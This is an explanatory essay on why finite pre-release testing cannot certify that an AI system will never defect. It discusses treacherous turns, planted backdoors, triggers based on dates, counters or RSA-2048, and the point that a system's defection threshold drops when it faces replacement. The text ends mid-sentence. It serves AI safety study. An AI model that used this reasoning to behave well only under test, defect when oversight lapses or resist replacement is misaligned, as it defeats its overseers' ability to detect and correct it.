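# Why no fixed test horizon rules out later defection by an AI system

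## Claims about every input and all future time

Before developers release an AI system, they usually run it on test inputs and look at what it does. Testers can only try inputs up to some length, let the system work for some number of steps, and finish on some date. But they want to know whether the system will ever defect, that is, act in a way its developers and users would not accept. A system can behave acceptably everywhere within the bounds of a test and unacceptably somewhere past them. Such a late-switch system passes the test, but the claim that it will never defect is false.

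Philosophers and AI safety researchers discuss one form of this possibility, the treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates only as long as defecting would fail. Researchers in machine-learning security study another, backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and a particular kind of input triggers. To see how either one affects a test result, it helps to define "always behaves well" precisely, which takes a little notation.

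### Systems as policies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies programs learning from the results of their own actions, describes systems broadly enough to state claims about every input and all future time. At each time step, the system takes an action and receives an observation. The history at a given moment is the list of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that assigns to every history an action, or a probability for each available action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces policies to specify what an agent does "in any possible situation", and *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats agent and policy as the same thing. For a chatbot that can use software tools, the history contains the operator's instructions, the conversation, the documents the chatbot has opened and every reply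 from a tool. The action is its next message or command.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows a policy to be any rule that chooses actions based on the complete history, whereas standard reinforcement learning usually assumes that only the latest observation matters. A policy can therefore count its own steps or react to a sentence it received a year earlier. A program that learns from experience still follows one fixed rule, because everything it has learned came from its history. If engineers install new weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), they have replaced the policy, and the earlier test results concern the old one.

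Let $\pi$ be the policy and $A(h)$ the set of acceptable actions at history $h$. The set depends on $h` because, for example, paying a bill is acceptable only if it hasn't already been paid. "This system never defects" then means that $\pi(h) \in A(h)$ for every history $h$. If the policy is random, the strict reading is that every action with nonzero probability at $h$ lies in $A(h)$. A developer might accept a tiny probability of other actions, which changes the statistics of testing, but the claim still covers every history. Deciding what belongs in $A(h)$ is hard, but the problem with fixed test horizons remains even when everyone agrees on it, so this section assumes agreement.

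### An assistant that pays invoices

Take an assistant that handles a firm's payments. At each step an invoice comes in, and the assistant pays it, holds it or asks a human. Paying is acceptable only if the invoice matches an approved order, the money goes to the supplier's account on file, and nobody has paid it already. The firm tests the assistant in 10,000 simulated runs, none of them longer than 1,000 invoices, and finds no fault. It might now make any of these claims:

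- For every history $h$ that occurred in the tests, $\pi(h) \in A(h)$.
- For every history $h$ of at most 1,000 steps, $\pi(h) \in A(h)$.
- For every history $h$, $\pi(h) \in A(h)$.

Each claim implies the ones above it, and none implies the ones below.

Suppose the assistant also pays any invoice with one particular twelve-digit reference number, even without an order. Even if every run goes to full length with random reference numbers, the testers try at most ten million numbers out of a trillion, so their chance of hitting the right one is about one in 100,000. The assistant will very probably be acceptable on every history in the tests, although it fails on some history of a single step. Now suppose a different assistant has no special number but sends the money to a stranger's account once it has handled 5,000 invoices. More tests of the same length would improve the firm's chance of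 finding the first fault, but they cannot reveal the second, because this assistant is faultless on every history of up to 1,000 steps.

Checking every history up to some length is mostly a thought experiment. If there were only 1,000 distinguishable invoices and three possible responses to each, there would be 3,000 combinations per step and about $6 \times 10^{34}$ histories of ten steps. The argument against fixed bounds holds even if a tester could check them all, because it concerns only histories longer than those checked.

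Testing can, however, refute the claim that a system never defects. Every defection happens at some definite step, so a single finite history containing one disproves the claim. Computer scientists call a claim that something bad never happens a "safety property."

### Three ways to measure how far a check reaches

The verification horizon of a check is the greatest input length, number of steps or date that it covers. For the payments assistant, these three limits might be a 20-page invoice, a run of 1,000 invoices and the end of the financial year. A check can cover long inputs but only a short period, as when testers have tried 300-page contracts but never run the assistant through a second month.

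The date can affect a policy only through something in its history, such as the timestamp on an invoice or an answer from the computer's clock. Testers can therefore simulate a later date by supplying a false one, provided the system can't tell that it is false. But to test the system at step 5,000, they must either run 5,000 steps or write a convincing record of them.

A test can cover too few steps to reveal a model's failures even if the model isn't planning to defect later. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks ("long-horizon" refers to the length of the tasks). Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.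 It explains that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which evaluations meant for models with shorter tasks may miss. This could happen even if the model were no more likely to go wrong at step 5,000 than at step 5, so the episode is evidence that short tests can miss failures, but hardly any evidence that models start to behave differently late in a run. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, and that testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

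### A turn that follows from a goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a much more deliberate kind of late switch in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage also published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines years in which driverless vehicles have fewer accidents and military robots cause less collateral damage as they grow more capable. People infer from this real data that smarter systems are safer. A research group then tests an early general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep it from doing damage. The AI behaves better as the group raises its intelligence. The final results are as good as they could be, so the group lets it out.

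Bostrom argues that the trend can reverse. More intelligence makes the AI more cooperative up to what he calls a pivot point, after which it strikes "without warning or provocation" and begins to reshape the world according to its own values. *Treacherous Turn*, a page on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), gives reasons why this needs no change of goal. Until an agent is capable enough to take what it wants, it may do better by trading and coordinating with others than by using force. Similarly, an agent that cannot yet resist being shut down by its operators has a reason to look friendly, and loses that reason once it can resist. The agent follows the same policy throughout, but its behavior changes when its history changes from one in which defecting would fail to one in which it would succeed.

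Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept its own termination, and even malfunction in some reassuring way, if it expects the engineers to build a successor with a similar goal and to trust that successor more. In another of his cases, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and it gives helpful answers and earns money because it has no other means of doing so. Then it becomes clever enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably.

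The electrode case does not quite fit the usual definition of a treacherous turn. LessWrong's wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* describes a system that "has been pretending to be aligned due to its relative weakness", but the sponsor's AI was not pretending before its discovery. This is arguably worse for a tester than pretense, because there is no hidden plan to find during the tests.

Bostrom's story is a thought experiment. It shows that a system with the wrong sort of goal could get excellent test results and still defect later. Whether training produces such goals is an empirical question, and the story is not evidence either way.

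### A trigger that someone planted

Nobody has to speculate about goals with a backdoor, because an attacker puts the behaviour in. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who outsources the training of a neural network to an attacker. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the trained weights only if the network's accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target $a^*$. The attacker must reach $a^*$ without seeing that set. The attacker also picks a secret property $P$, the trigger, and wants the network's answer to differ from that of an honestly trained network on every input $x$ with $P(x) = 1$.

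The researchers did this mainly by poisoning the training data, adding samples and labels of the attacker's choosing. Their network misread a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a trigger such as a yellow Post-it note, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored US network to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average. So the backdoor can survive the user's own later training, and testing on a validation set of ordinary signs would not reveal it.

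The US standards agency NIST (2025) says in its glossary that an effective trojan (a near-synonym of backdoor) needs a trigger that is rare in normal operation, because users would otherwise become suspicious. A test set that resembles normal use will therefore seldom contain the trigger.

A backdoored model and a system heading for a treacherous turn are similar as policies, because both behave acceptably on ordinary histories and unacceptably on special ones. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), builds on this similarity. A deceptively aligned system would reason about the objective of its training and perform well on it until it met clues that it had left training. ARC calls inputs with such clues defection triggers and compares them to backdoor triggers. The main difference, according to ARC, is that an adversary makes a backdoor,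 whereas a deceptively aligned model would come out of ordinary training. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the same research, says this is conceivable because current training methods are good at improving average performance on the kind of input they use but give no good guarantee about the worst case.

Where a tester should look depends on where the trigger comes from. An attacker can choose any rare pattern as a trigger, such as a yellow sticker, and a tester has no particular reason to guess it. The trigger of a treacherous turn follows from the system's goal, because the system defects when defecting would work. Testers can describe such situations in advance, but staging one convincingly is hard, and creating a real one is dangerous.

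### Checks from outside and from inside

A black-box check uses only observed inputs and outputs. A white-box check may also use the system's code, weights or internal state. Definitions of white-box access vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) includes weights, activations (the intermediate values a network computes) and the ability to fine-tune the model, but puts source code and training data in a separate category. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code and usually leaves out training data.

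The two papers also weigh black-box evidence differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit. Such an audit requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings, and an AI system, unlike a firm's human recruiters, is easy to query repeatedly. The paper adds that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for the inputs the auditor tried, as long as users get the same system and the same inputs, but it does not follow for untested inputs. Casper and colleagues stress that the space of inputs is so vast that evaluators have to rely on heuristics to pick relevant ones, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs on just those cases without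 fixing the underlying flaw.

Black-box testers who stop at 1,000 invoices get the same record from the assistant that counts to 5,000 as they would from an honest one, so a verdict based only on that record must be the same for both. If the assistant is an ordinary program, anyone who reads the code will find the line with 5,000 in it. In a neural network, the counter might be spread across many weights in a form that nobody knows how to read. ARC cites a harder case, in which a cryptographic method is used to plant a backdoor that a defender cannot feasibly detect, even with full white-box access to the model. Examining a system's internals can support conclusions that no black-box check could, but only if someone can understand what they find there.

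### When a bound would be enough

Checking only up to a fixed length is sound when the system never runs for longer than that. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) assumes that every interaction lasts exactly $n$ actions and observations. If the firm retires its payments assistant after 1,000 invoices, a history of 5,000 steps never occurs, and checking every history up to 1,000 steps covers every case. The number 1,000 is then a sufficient horizon, meaning that any system of the kind in question that behaves well up to that point always behaves well. It is sufficient because of how the firm uses the assistant, which the firm could not have learned from the test runs.

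A structural assumption restricts which systems or histories are possible. It may concern memory, size, architecture, inputs or training, and it may or may not hold for the systems people build. The remaining questions are why a fixed bound fails without such an assumption, and what one would have to assume for some bound to succeed.

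## Why no fixed bound is enough

The payments assistant that turned bad after 5,000 invoices is one of infinitely many late-switch systems. A simple construction turns any well-behaved system into one that switches after any given verification horizon. Let $G$ be a good policy, and let $b$ be an action that is never acceptable, such as sending the firm's whole balance to a stranger. For each number $n$, define a policy $D_n$ by $D_n(h) = G(h)$ if the history $h$ has at most $n$ steps, and $D_n(h) = b$ if it has more. For example, $D_{1000}$ treats the first 1,000 invoices exactly as $G$ would, then empties the account at the next one. The same construction works if $n$ stands for the length of an input or for a date.

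As with the assistant that counts to 5,000, a black-box tester whose horizon is $n$ gets the same record from $D_n$ as from $G$, even if she chooses each input based on earlier answers. If the policy or the tester makes random choices, the records may differ from run to run, but each possible record is as probable with $D_n$ as with $G$, so the two policies are equally likely to pass. The check therefore either passes the bad policy $D_n$ or rejects the good policy $G$.

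*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) states this dilemma in terms of formal verification. A check is sound if it never certifies a bad system and complete if it never rejects a good one. If a good and a bad system give the same answers to every query, the check must give both the same verdict, so it either certifies the bad one and is unsound or rejects the good one and is incomplete. A tester can stay sound by rejecting every system, but then the check doesn't help her decide which to release.

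*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an "indistinguishability set" as all the hypotheses about a system that predict the same distribution of test data. The data cannot single out one member of the set. For a check with horizon $n$, the set that contains $G$ also contains $D_n$, $D_{n+1}$, $D_{n+2}$ and so on without end. Santos-Grueiro's theorem is about systems that respond to some signal correlated with the evaluation. For $D_n$, that signal is simply the number of steps, which is correlated with testing because tests are short.

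### The bound comes first

Although for each bound $n$ there is a bad system that passes, no single bad system passes for every $n$. Every bad system first fails at some definite step, so a check of every history up to that length will find the failure. For example, $D_{1000}$ fails as soon as a tester gives it invoice number 1,001.

So a tester who could check every history up to any length she liked would eventually expose any bad system if she kept extending the horizon. But she would never know when to stop, because a clean record up to any given length doesn't show that the system is good. If she has to fix $n$ in advance, some bad system will pass every check up to length $n$.

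Let $T(\pi)$ be the length of the shortest history at which the policy $\pi$ does something unacceptable. A number $N$ is a sufficient horizon for a class of systems exactly when $T(\pi) \le N$ for every bad system $\pi$ in the class. Since $T(D_n) = n + 1$, a class that contains $D_n$ for every $n$ has no sufficient horizon. A finite class always has one, because a finite set of finite numbers has a largest member. A limit on system size could therefore help by making the class finite, but finding that largest number or running a test that long may still be infeasible.

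### Two premises

The argument depends on two premises:

- **The black-box premise:** the verdict depends only on the inputs and outputs observed within the horizon.
- **The possibility premise:** whenever $G$ is one of the possible systems, so is $D_n$.

Structural assumptions contradict the possibility premise. For example, a system with too little memory to count to 1,000 cannot be $D_{1000}$. But excluding every $D_n$ is not enough, because the argument works equally well with any other system that passes the test and later fails. An assumption gives a sufficient horizon only if it rules out every switch to defection after some point. White-box methods drop the black-box premise instead. $D_n$ remains a possible system, but evaluators look inside the system being tested for evidence that it is not $D_n$.

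Agarwal uses a toy example to show how much depends on each premise. Each system has one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if its input $x$ is greater than $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. The systems with $\theta = 0.04$ and $\theta = 0.06$ give different answers only when $0.04 < x \le 0.06$, so a tester whose queries all miss that interval cannot tell them apart. Agarwal also proves that $n$ queries always leave a gap of width at least $1/(n+1)$. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to reject some aligned systems.

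But a tester who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can query $x = 0.05$. The answer 1 proves that $\theta$ is below 0.05, and the answer 0 excludes every aligned system except the one with $\theta$ exactly 0.05. Even with infinitely many inputs and possible systems, this one query nearly settles whether the system is aligned, because the tester already knows that it is a threshold function. Agarwal's general theorem avoids this problem by assuming that for any finite set of queries, there are two systems that give the same answers but differ in alignment. This assumption is much like the possibility premise, so the theorem gives no independent reason to believe that premise. The proof also assumes that the verifier only sends queries, but a verifier who could read $\theta$ would not need any.

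Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the classic case for opening the box. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are $2^{54}$ possible multiplications, a finite number, so in principle a tester could try them all. At some tens of microseconds each, this would take more than 10,000 years. Sampling would cover a negligible fraction and might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to take the structure of the mechanism into account, and that testing can reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". (Taken literally this is too strong, since one can test a circuit with four possible inputs completely.)

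Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who has the full text of a program and unlimited time, and who must decide whether the program will ever perform a forbidden operation. Suppose the program first runs some other computation and performs the forbidden operation only if that computation halts. The program is then safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A method that supplied a checkable certificate for every safe program and for no unsafe one would therefore certify exactly the computations that never halt, which Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. Restricting the rule to the first $T$ steps makes it decidable, but any checker that is always right must take essentially $T$ steps on some program.

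This theorem is about the whole class of programs with no limit on time or memory, so a gatekeeper can still prove many individual programs safe. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs, and on others designed to contradict the gatekeeper, and concluded that the obstruction arises in adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is somewhat reassuring about random programs, but they are not much like trained neural networks.

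### Claims that no finite history can refute

A single defection disproves the claim that a system never defects, but no finite test can disprove some other claims that developers might care about. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the definitions that computer scientists use for both kinds of claim. In these definitions, a run of a program is an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated if the program stops, and a property is a set of such sequences.

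A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation could satisfy the property. "The assistant never pays the same invoice twice" is an example, because once the second payment has gone out, nothing later in the run can make the claim true. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The assistant will eventually hand back control" is an example, because an assistant that has kept control for 10,000 steps may still hand it back at the next one.

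The construction of $D_n$ has a mirror image for liveness. Let $K$ be an assistant that keeps control forever, and let $K_n$ copy $K$ for $n$ steps and then hand control back. A black-box tester who rejects $K$ after $n$ steps must also reject $K_n$, even though $K_n$ does what its developers promised. Her fixed horizon, which already prevented her from establishing that a good system meets the safety claim, therefore also prevents her from establishing that a bad one violates the liveness claim.

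She can sometimes confirm a liveness claim about a single run. If the assistant hands back control at step 40, she has confirmed that it eventually does so in that run. But the firm wants to know that it will do so after every request, in every run. Pérez-Acle considers a similar requirement, that a program eventually gives a valid answer to every input, and proves that no procedure can confirm all and only the programs that meet it. No procedure can confirm all and only the programs that violate it either.

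A deadline lets testers catch an assistant that fails to hand back control. "The assistant hands back control within 100 steps of any request" is a safety property, because a missed deadline cannot be repaired later. But this rule also fails an assistant that needed 105 steps for a good reason, and a clean test still does not establish what will happen at later requests.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property of single runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The assistant pays only approved invoices until it hands back control, which it eventually does" combines one of each. Some requirements, however, compare two runs. Pérez-Acle's version of confidentiality, for instance, requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it received. If the reports differ at some position, the observer has found a leak. If one report is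 only shorter so far, the program may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may be slow. No finite observation can distinguish these cases, so an observer can never confirm some leaks.

### A late failure that nobody planned

Patterns in arithmetic can break very late without anyone having picked the place, whereas $D_n$ looks artificial because somebody has to pick $n$ and write it into the rule. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that for every $N$ from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to $N$ have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Counted this way, $12 = 2 \times 2 \times 3$ has three prime factors and 1 has none. Among the numbers from 1 to 10, exactly half have an odd number of prime factors (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8).

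Every case anyone had computed agreed with Pólya's conjecture. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved it false without exhibiting a counterexample, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that it first fails at $N = 906{,}150{,}257$.

Suppose a programmer in 1950 had written an assistant that computes this sum at every step from the second onwards. It behaves well as long as Pólya's inequality holds at the current step number, and otherwise does $b$. The program would be short and contain no nine-digit number. At one step per second, it would behave well for almost 29 years. The programmer might have believed that it would never do $b$, and a colleague who read all the code could not have corrected him without new mathematics. The description of a late switch can therefore be shorter than the number of the step at which it happens. This matters for whether training favours systems that never switch.

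Pérez-Acle gives a similar example. A program searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It passes all tests of between ten and a million steps, but nobody currently knows whether it is safe.

Somebody wrote the bad action into both programs, but nobody planned when it would occur. The examples show that a late switch doesn't require a schemer who has set the time. They are not evidence about how often training produces anything similar.

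### Bridges, calculators and people

The construction uses nothing specific to AI, so one objection is that if it shows we can't trust a tested AI system, it also seems to show that we can't trust anything. Let $G$ be a bridge that carries its traffic safely, and $D_n$ a bridge that does so for $n$ days and then collapses. Watching $D_n$ for $n$ days will not distinguish it from $G$. The same problem arises with a calculator that gets its first $n$ multiplications right and all later ones wrong, or an employee who is honest only for the first $n$ working days. Yet people cross bridges, and they would think it silly to refuse on these grounds.

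The legal scholar John Danaher made this complaint against Bostrom in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). Bostrom had used the treacherous turn to answer critics who proposed relying on sandbox tests. Danaher compares this answer to the theist's claim that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. In both cases, he argues, an appeal to a superior mind blocks an ordinary inference from how things seem to how they are. He suggests that the treacherous turn is in effect David Hume's scepticism about induction, applied only to AI. Hume argued that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, a doubt everyone rightly ignores in daily life. Danaher adds that, absurd as it sounds, the argument implies that for all we know IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was already superintelligent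 and biding its time.

Philosophers know the general problem from Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. The LessWrong post *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* gives the everyday example of gravity, which has worked every year so far. That record is consistent with gravity stopping in 2026, 2027 or any later year. The post accepts that we may choose the simplest explanation when we study nature, but denies that we can safely do so with language models.

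The reply to the objection is that we have reasons to trust a bridge besides the fact that it is still standing. Engineers know how steel behaves under load, and a girder has no mechanism for tracking time. Bridges do sometimes fail late, through metal fatigue, but engineers understand fatigue well enough to know when to inspect. Dijkstra's multiplier was too large to test exhaustively, but its designers could still reason about it from the structure of the circuit. The grounds are weaker with people. We know something about human motives and about what fraudsters stand to lose, but many firms still require a second signature on large payments, even from an employee with a clean twenty-year record. In each case we have independent grounds for thinking late switches impossible or rare, and so for denying the possibility premise. The same is true of Watson, whose engineers knew they had not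 built a system capable of plotting against them.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) examines a naive argument for safety. The argument starts with even odds that an AI is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned AI would defect on each input with a probability of, for example, 1%, independently of the others. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is misaligned are $0.99^{1000}$ to 1, which is less than 1 in 20,000. But if one misaligned system in a hundred is like $D_{1000}$, which is certain to pass, the same tests bring the odds down only to about 1 in 100. Further tests of the same length can never bring the odds below that, because they are evidence only against misaligned systems that would sometimes fail early. We know from physics that the share of such cases is tiny for bridges, but somebody has to estimate it for an advanced AI system,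 and they can't get that estimate from the test results.

Strategic behaviour is also a reason to expect late switches in AI that doesn't apply to steel. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* points out that the naive argument treats the AI's strategy as fixed, whereas a strategic AI might act differently in testing and in use. Danaher reports Bostrom's view that an advanced AI could play a much longer and more deceptive game than a typical human. Danaher also allows that, if we really cannot tell what such a system would do, his comparison may mean we should be more worried than Bostrom is and stop developing AI altogether.

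The reply does not support the most sweeping conclusion drawn from the argument. *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, claims to prove that we can never know whether a language model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until after it misbehaves. If the existence of infinitely many misaligned alternatives were enough to establish this, nobody could know that a bridge will stand tomorrow either. The objection defeats that version of the argument, but not the narrower claim that a clean record up to a fixed horizon cannot establish good behaviour by itself, because this is true of bridges as well.

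But if trust in a bridge rests on physics as well as on its record, then trust in an AI system must also rest on something besides its record, and anyone who relies on a test has to say what that is. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that verification can prove the absence of defects in traditional systems but not in AI systems, because nobody can meaningfully analyse their inner structure and because their inputs and outputs, when they are linguistic, need interpretation before anyone can judge them right or wrong. This is too strong as a general rule. Agarwal points to software that proves certain precisely stated properties of small neural networks, although its running time can grow exponentially. But nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model will behave acceptably in every conversation. A firm that wants to rely on its 1,000-invoice test therefore has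 to give some other reason to believe that its assistant is not $D_{1000}$.

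## Dates, lengths, rare inputs and opportunities as triggers

The policy $D_n$ switches after $n$ steps. Other late-switch systems might react to a date, a long document, a rare string or a good chance of success. A trigger can be any condition on the history that the system can detect. Triggers differ in what the system has to observe and in how likely a longer test is to set them off.

### Counters, dates and long documents

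A system that defects after 5,000 steps needs a record of how many steps it has taken. It may keep a count in memory or find its earlier steps in its input, as a chatbot does when it receives the whole conversation with each new message. A test of 5,001 steps sets off this trigger whichever invoices the tester uses, because every invoice adds to the count.

A false timestamp may not fool a system that defects after a certain date. The system might also infer the date from news, prices or software versions, and nobody can write next year's news accurately. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post on how to stop trained models from failing badly on unusual inputs, points out that if the training data includes a lot of web text, the date is a good indicator of whether a model is still in training. Testers could run the test until the trigger date, but by then people may already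 be using the system.

A trigger based on input length needs no memory or clock. Suppose the payments assistant properly checks contracts of up to 300 pages and approves anything longer. The tester can expose this today by writing a single 301-page contract. With a counter, date or length limit, the system misbehaves on everything past a threshold, so a tester who goes far enough will find the fault. But as with $D_n$, she doesn't know how far is enough.

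### Rare inputs and accumulated conditions

The assistant that pays any invoice with one particular twelve-digit number only has to recognise that number. Longer test runs help only because the tester can try more numbers. At a thousand new numbers a second, she would need almost 16 years for a 50% chance of finding the right one.

A trigger need not be a single string. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists backdoors that respond to a fixed token (a word or piece of a word), a sentence structure, a writing style, or a statistical pattern spread over many words. A defender can block a single token, but if the trigger is a style, an attacker can keep writing new texts that set it off. Whether testing before release finds the trigger depends less on how many texts could set it off than on their share of the test inputs. If the test inputs are invoices and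 one in fifty has the trigger style, the tester will soon come across it. If the style is eighteenth-century legal English, she may never see it, even though an attacker could write any number of invoices that way.

A trigger can also depend on several interactions. Suppose an assistant empties the account after receiving invoices from three particular suppliers in a row. No single invoice triggers the fault, so a tester who restarts the assistant after each one will never see it. With 1,000 suppliers, there are a billion possible sequences of three. The firm's 10,000 runs of 1,000 invoices contain about ten million such sequences, so random invoices would have about a 1% chance of including the right one. If the trigger were five suppliers in a row, the chance would fall to about one in 100 million.

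To respond to such a condition, the system must carry information from one step to the next, either in memory or in text fed back to it, such as its own earlier outputs. The test must be long enough for the condition to build up and must contain the right events. For example, an assistant might defect once its human reviewers have approved 200 payments in a row without changes. If the testers simulate reviewers who correct every fiftieth payment, the test will never reach this trigger, however long it runs.

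### Opportunities

Reviewers who approve everything may have stopped paying attention, and a system with the wrong goal could treat that as an opportunity. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could really succeed in going rogue. To react to such contexts, a system has to judge what it can do, how closely people are watching, and whether the situation is real. The length of a test matters little here, because an opportunity may arise in the first hour of use even if there were none in ten million steps in a secure sandbox.

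A system of this kind needs no stored trigger. There may be no date, number or phrase in its weights for an inspector to find, because a goal and a judgement of when defection would succeed are enough. Suppose the system assigns the value $C$ to continued cooperation, $W$ to a successful defection and $L$ to a failed one, with $L < C < W$. Let $p(h)$ be its estimate, at history $h$, of the probability that defection would succeed. If it always chooses the option with the higher expected value, it defects exactly when

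$$p(h) > \frac{C - L}{W - L}.$$

With $C = 10$, $W = 100$ and $L = 0$, the system defects when it estimates that its chance of success is above 10%. The trigger is the set of all histories at which the estimate is above 10%, and nobody had to specify that set or even think of it.

The threshold can also change. If the operators announce that they will replace the system tomorrow, cooperation may be worth only 2 to it, and any chance of success above 2% is enough to make defection worthwhile. A tester who stages only situations in which the system could easily win would miss this case. The same weights might also defect within a week at a firm with lax controls and never at a firm with strict ones, so a year without defection at the second firm is little evidence of how they would behave at the first.

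Because the system acts on an estimate of its chances, it can make mistakes that expose it to testers. An overconfident system will defect in a sandbox where it has no real chance of success, and the testers will see it. But once they have discarded such systems, those that remain are either harmless or better at judging their chances.

Testers can also stage a fake opportunity. The LessWrong post *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, which is about models that hide their goals during training, argues that the staged situations would have to cover everything the model might meet in the real world, and that any gap could reveal the test. Some real situations are impossible to stage, such as a future with more powerful computers, which today's computers cannot simulate. The post concludes that black-box approaches are more or less hopeless. This seems too strong, since a system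 may not notice a gap, but testers can't assume it will miss one.

### A short trigger that nobody can produce

An opportunity can be hard to stage for many reasons at once. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who founded ARC, devised an example with a single, precise reason. In his description, quoted in a comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, the model picks a cryptographic puzzle, such as factoring the number RSA-2048. It behaves badly when it sees a solution and well otherwise.

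RSA-2048 is a number from a public factoring contest, with 617 decimal digits or 2,048 binary digits. It is the product of two primes that nobody has published. The model could easily check a proposed solution, because multiplying two large primes is quick, but finding the primes is much harder. SciTechDaily reported on a record-setting computation that broke a key of only 829 binary digits, and the difficulty rises steeply with length.

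Christiano's example concerns adversarial training, in which developers train a second model, the adversary, to find inputs that make the first behave badly, and then penalise the first for that behaviour. The adversary can understand perfectly what the model is doing and still fail, because it would have to factor RSA-2048 to produce the input that triggers defection. Somebody may well publish the factors one day, and a model in use at that time would defect.

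The trigger is short. The smaller of the two primes has at most 309 digits, about five lines of text, so it fits within a verification horizon of one step and one page. A tester who tried every string of 309 digits would find the fault, but there are $10^{309}$ of them.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about. It also considers conditions that nobody knows to be possible. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048 isn't prime, so it must have factors. If Christiano's model were an ordinary program, someone who read it could therefore prove that it is bad without seeing it misbehave. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests a different trigger, a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. (SHA-512 is a standard procedure that turns a text into a string of 512 binary digits.) According to the commenter, there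 is a strong conjecture that such a text exists, but no proof. With this trigger, as with the program that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, reading the code doesn't settle whether the model can ever defect.

One response is to ask the adversary for a description of the input instead of the input itself. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls such a description a pseudo-input. For Christiano's model it might be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is to occur in use, and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably if it does. She can't get the second estimate by testing the model on such an input, because nobody can produce one. She needs a way to get it from the model's internals, so the check is no longer black-box.

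Another commenter on the LessWrong post proposes letting the adversary make small edits to the model, such as changing "if RSA-2048 is factored, do bad" to "do bad". An aligned model should need larger edits before it misbehaves. Someone replied in the same thread that a model could make its check arbitrarily obscure, so that no small edit would trigger the bad behavior. The proposal might also flag harmless parts of a good model, such as a component that predicts what a hostile opponent will do.

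The LessWrong post describes the example as contrived, and there is no particular reason to expect a real model to wait for the factors of RSA-2048. But a system that defects only outside tests needs a sign that is easy to recognise and hard to fake, and the example shows how hard faking one can be.

### Theorems about backdoors

Nobody knows the solution to Christiano's puzzle, but someone who plants a backdoor can keep a secret that lets only them trigger it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that such a secret can let its holder change a model's decisions. They imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The company hands over the classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it take any application and compute a slightly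 altered version, perhaps with a different last digit in the amount requested, that gets the opposite decision.

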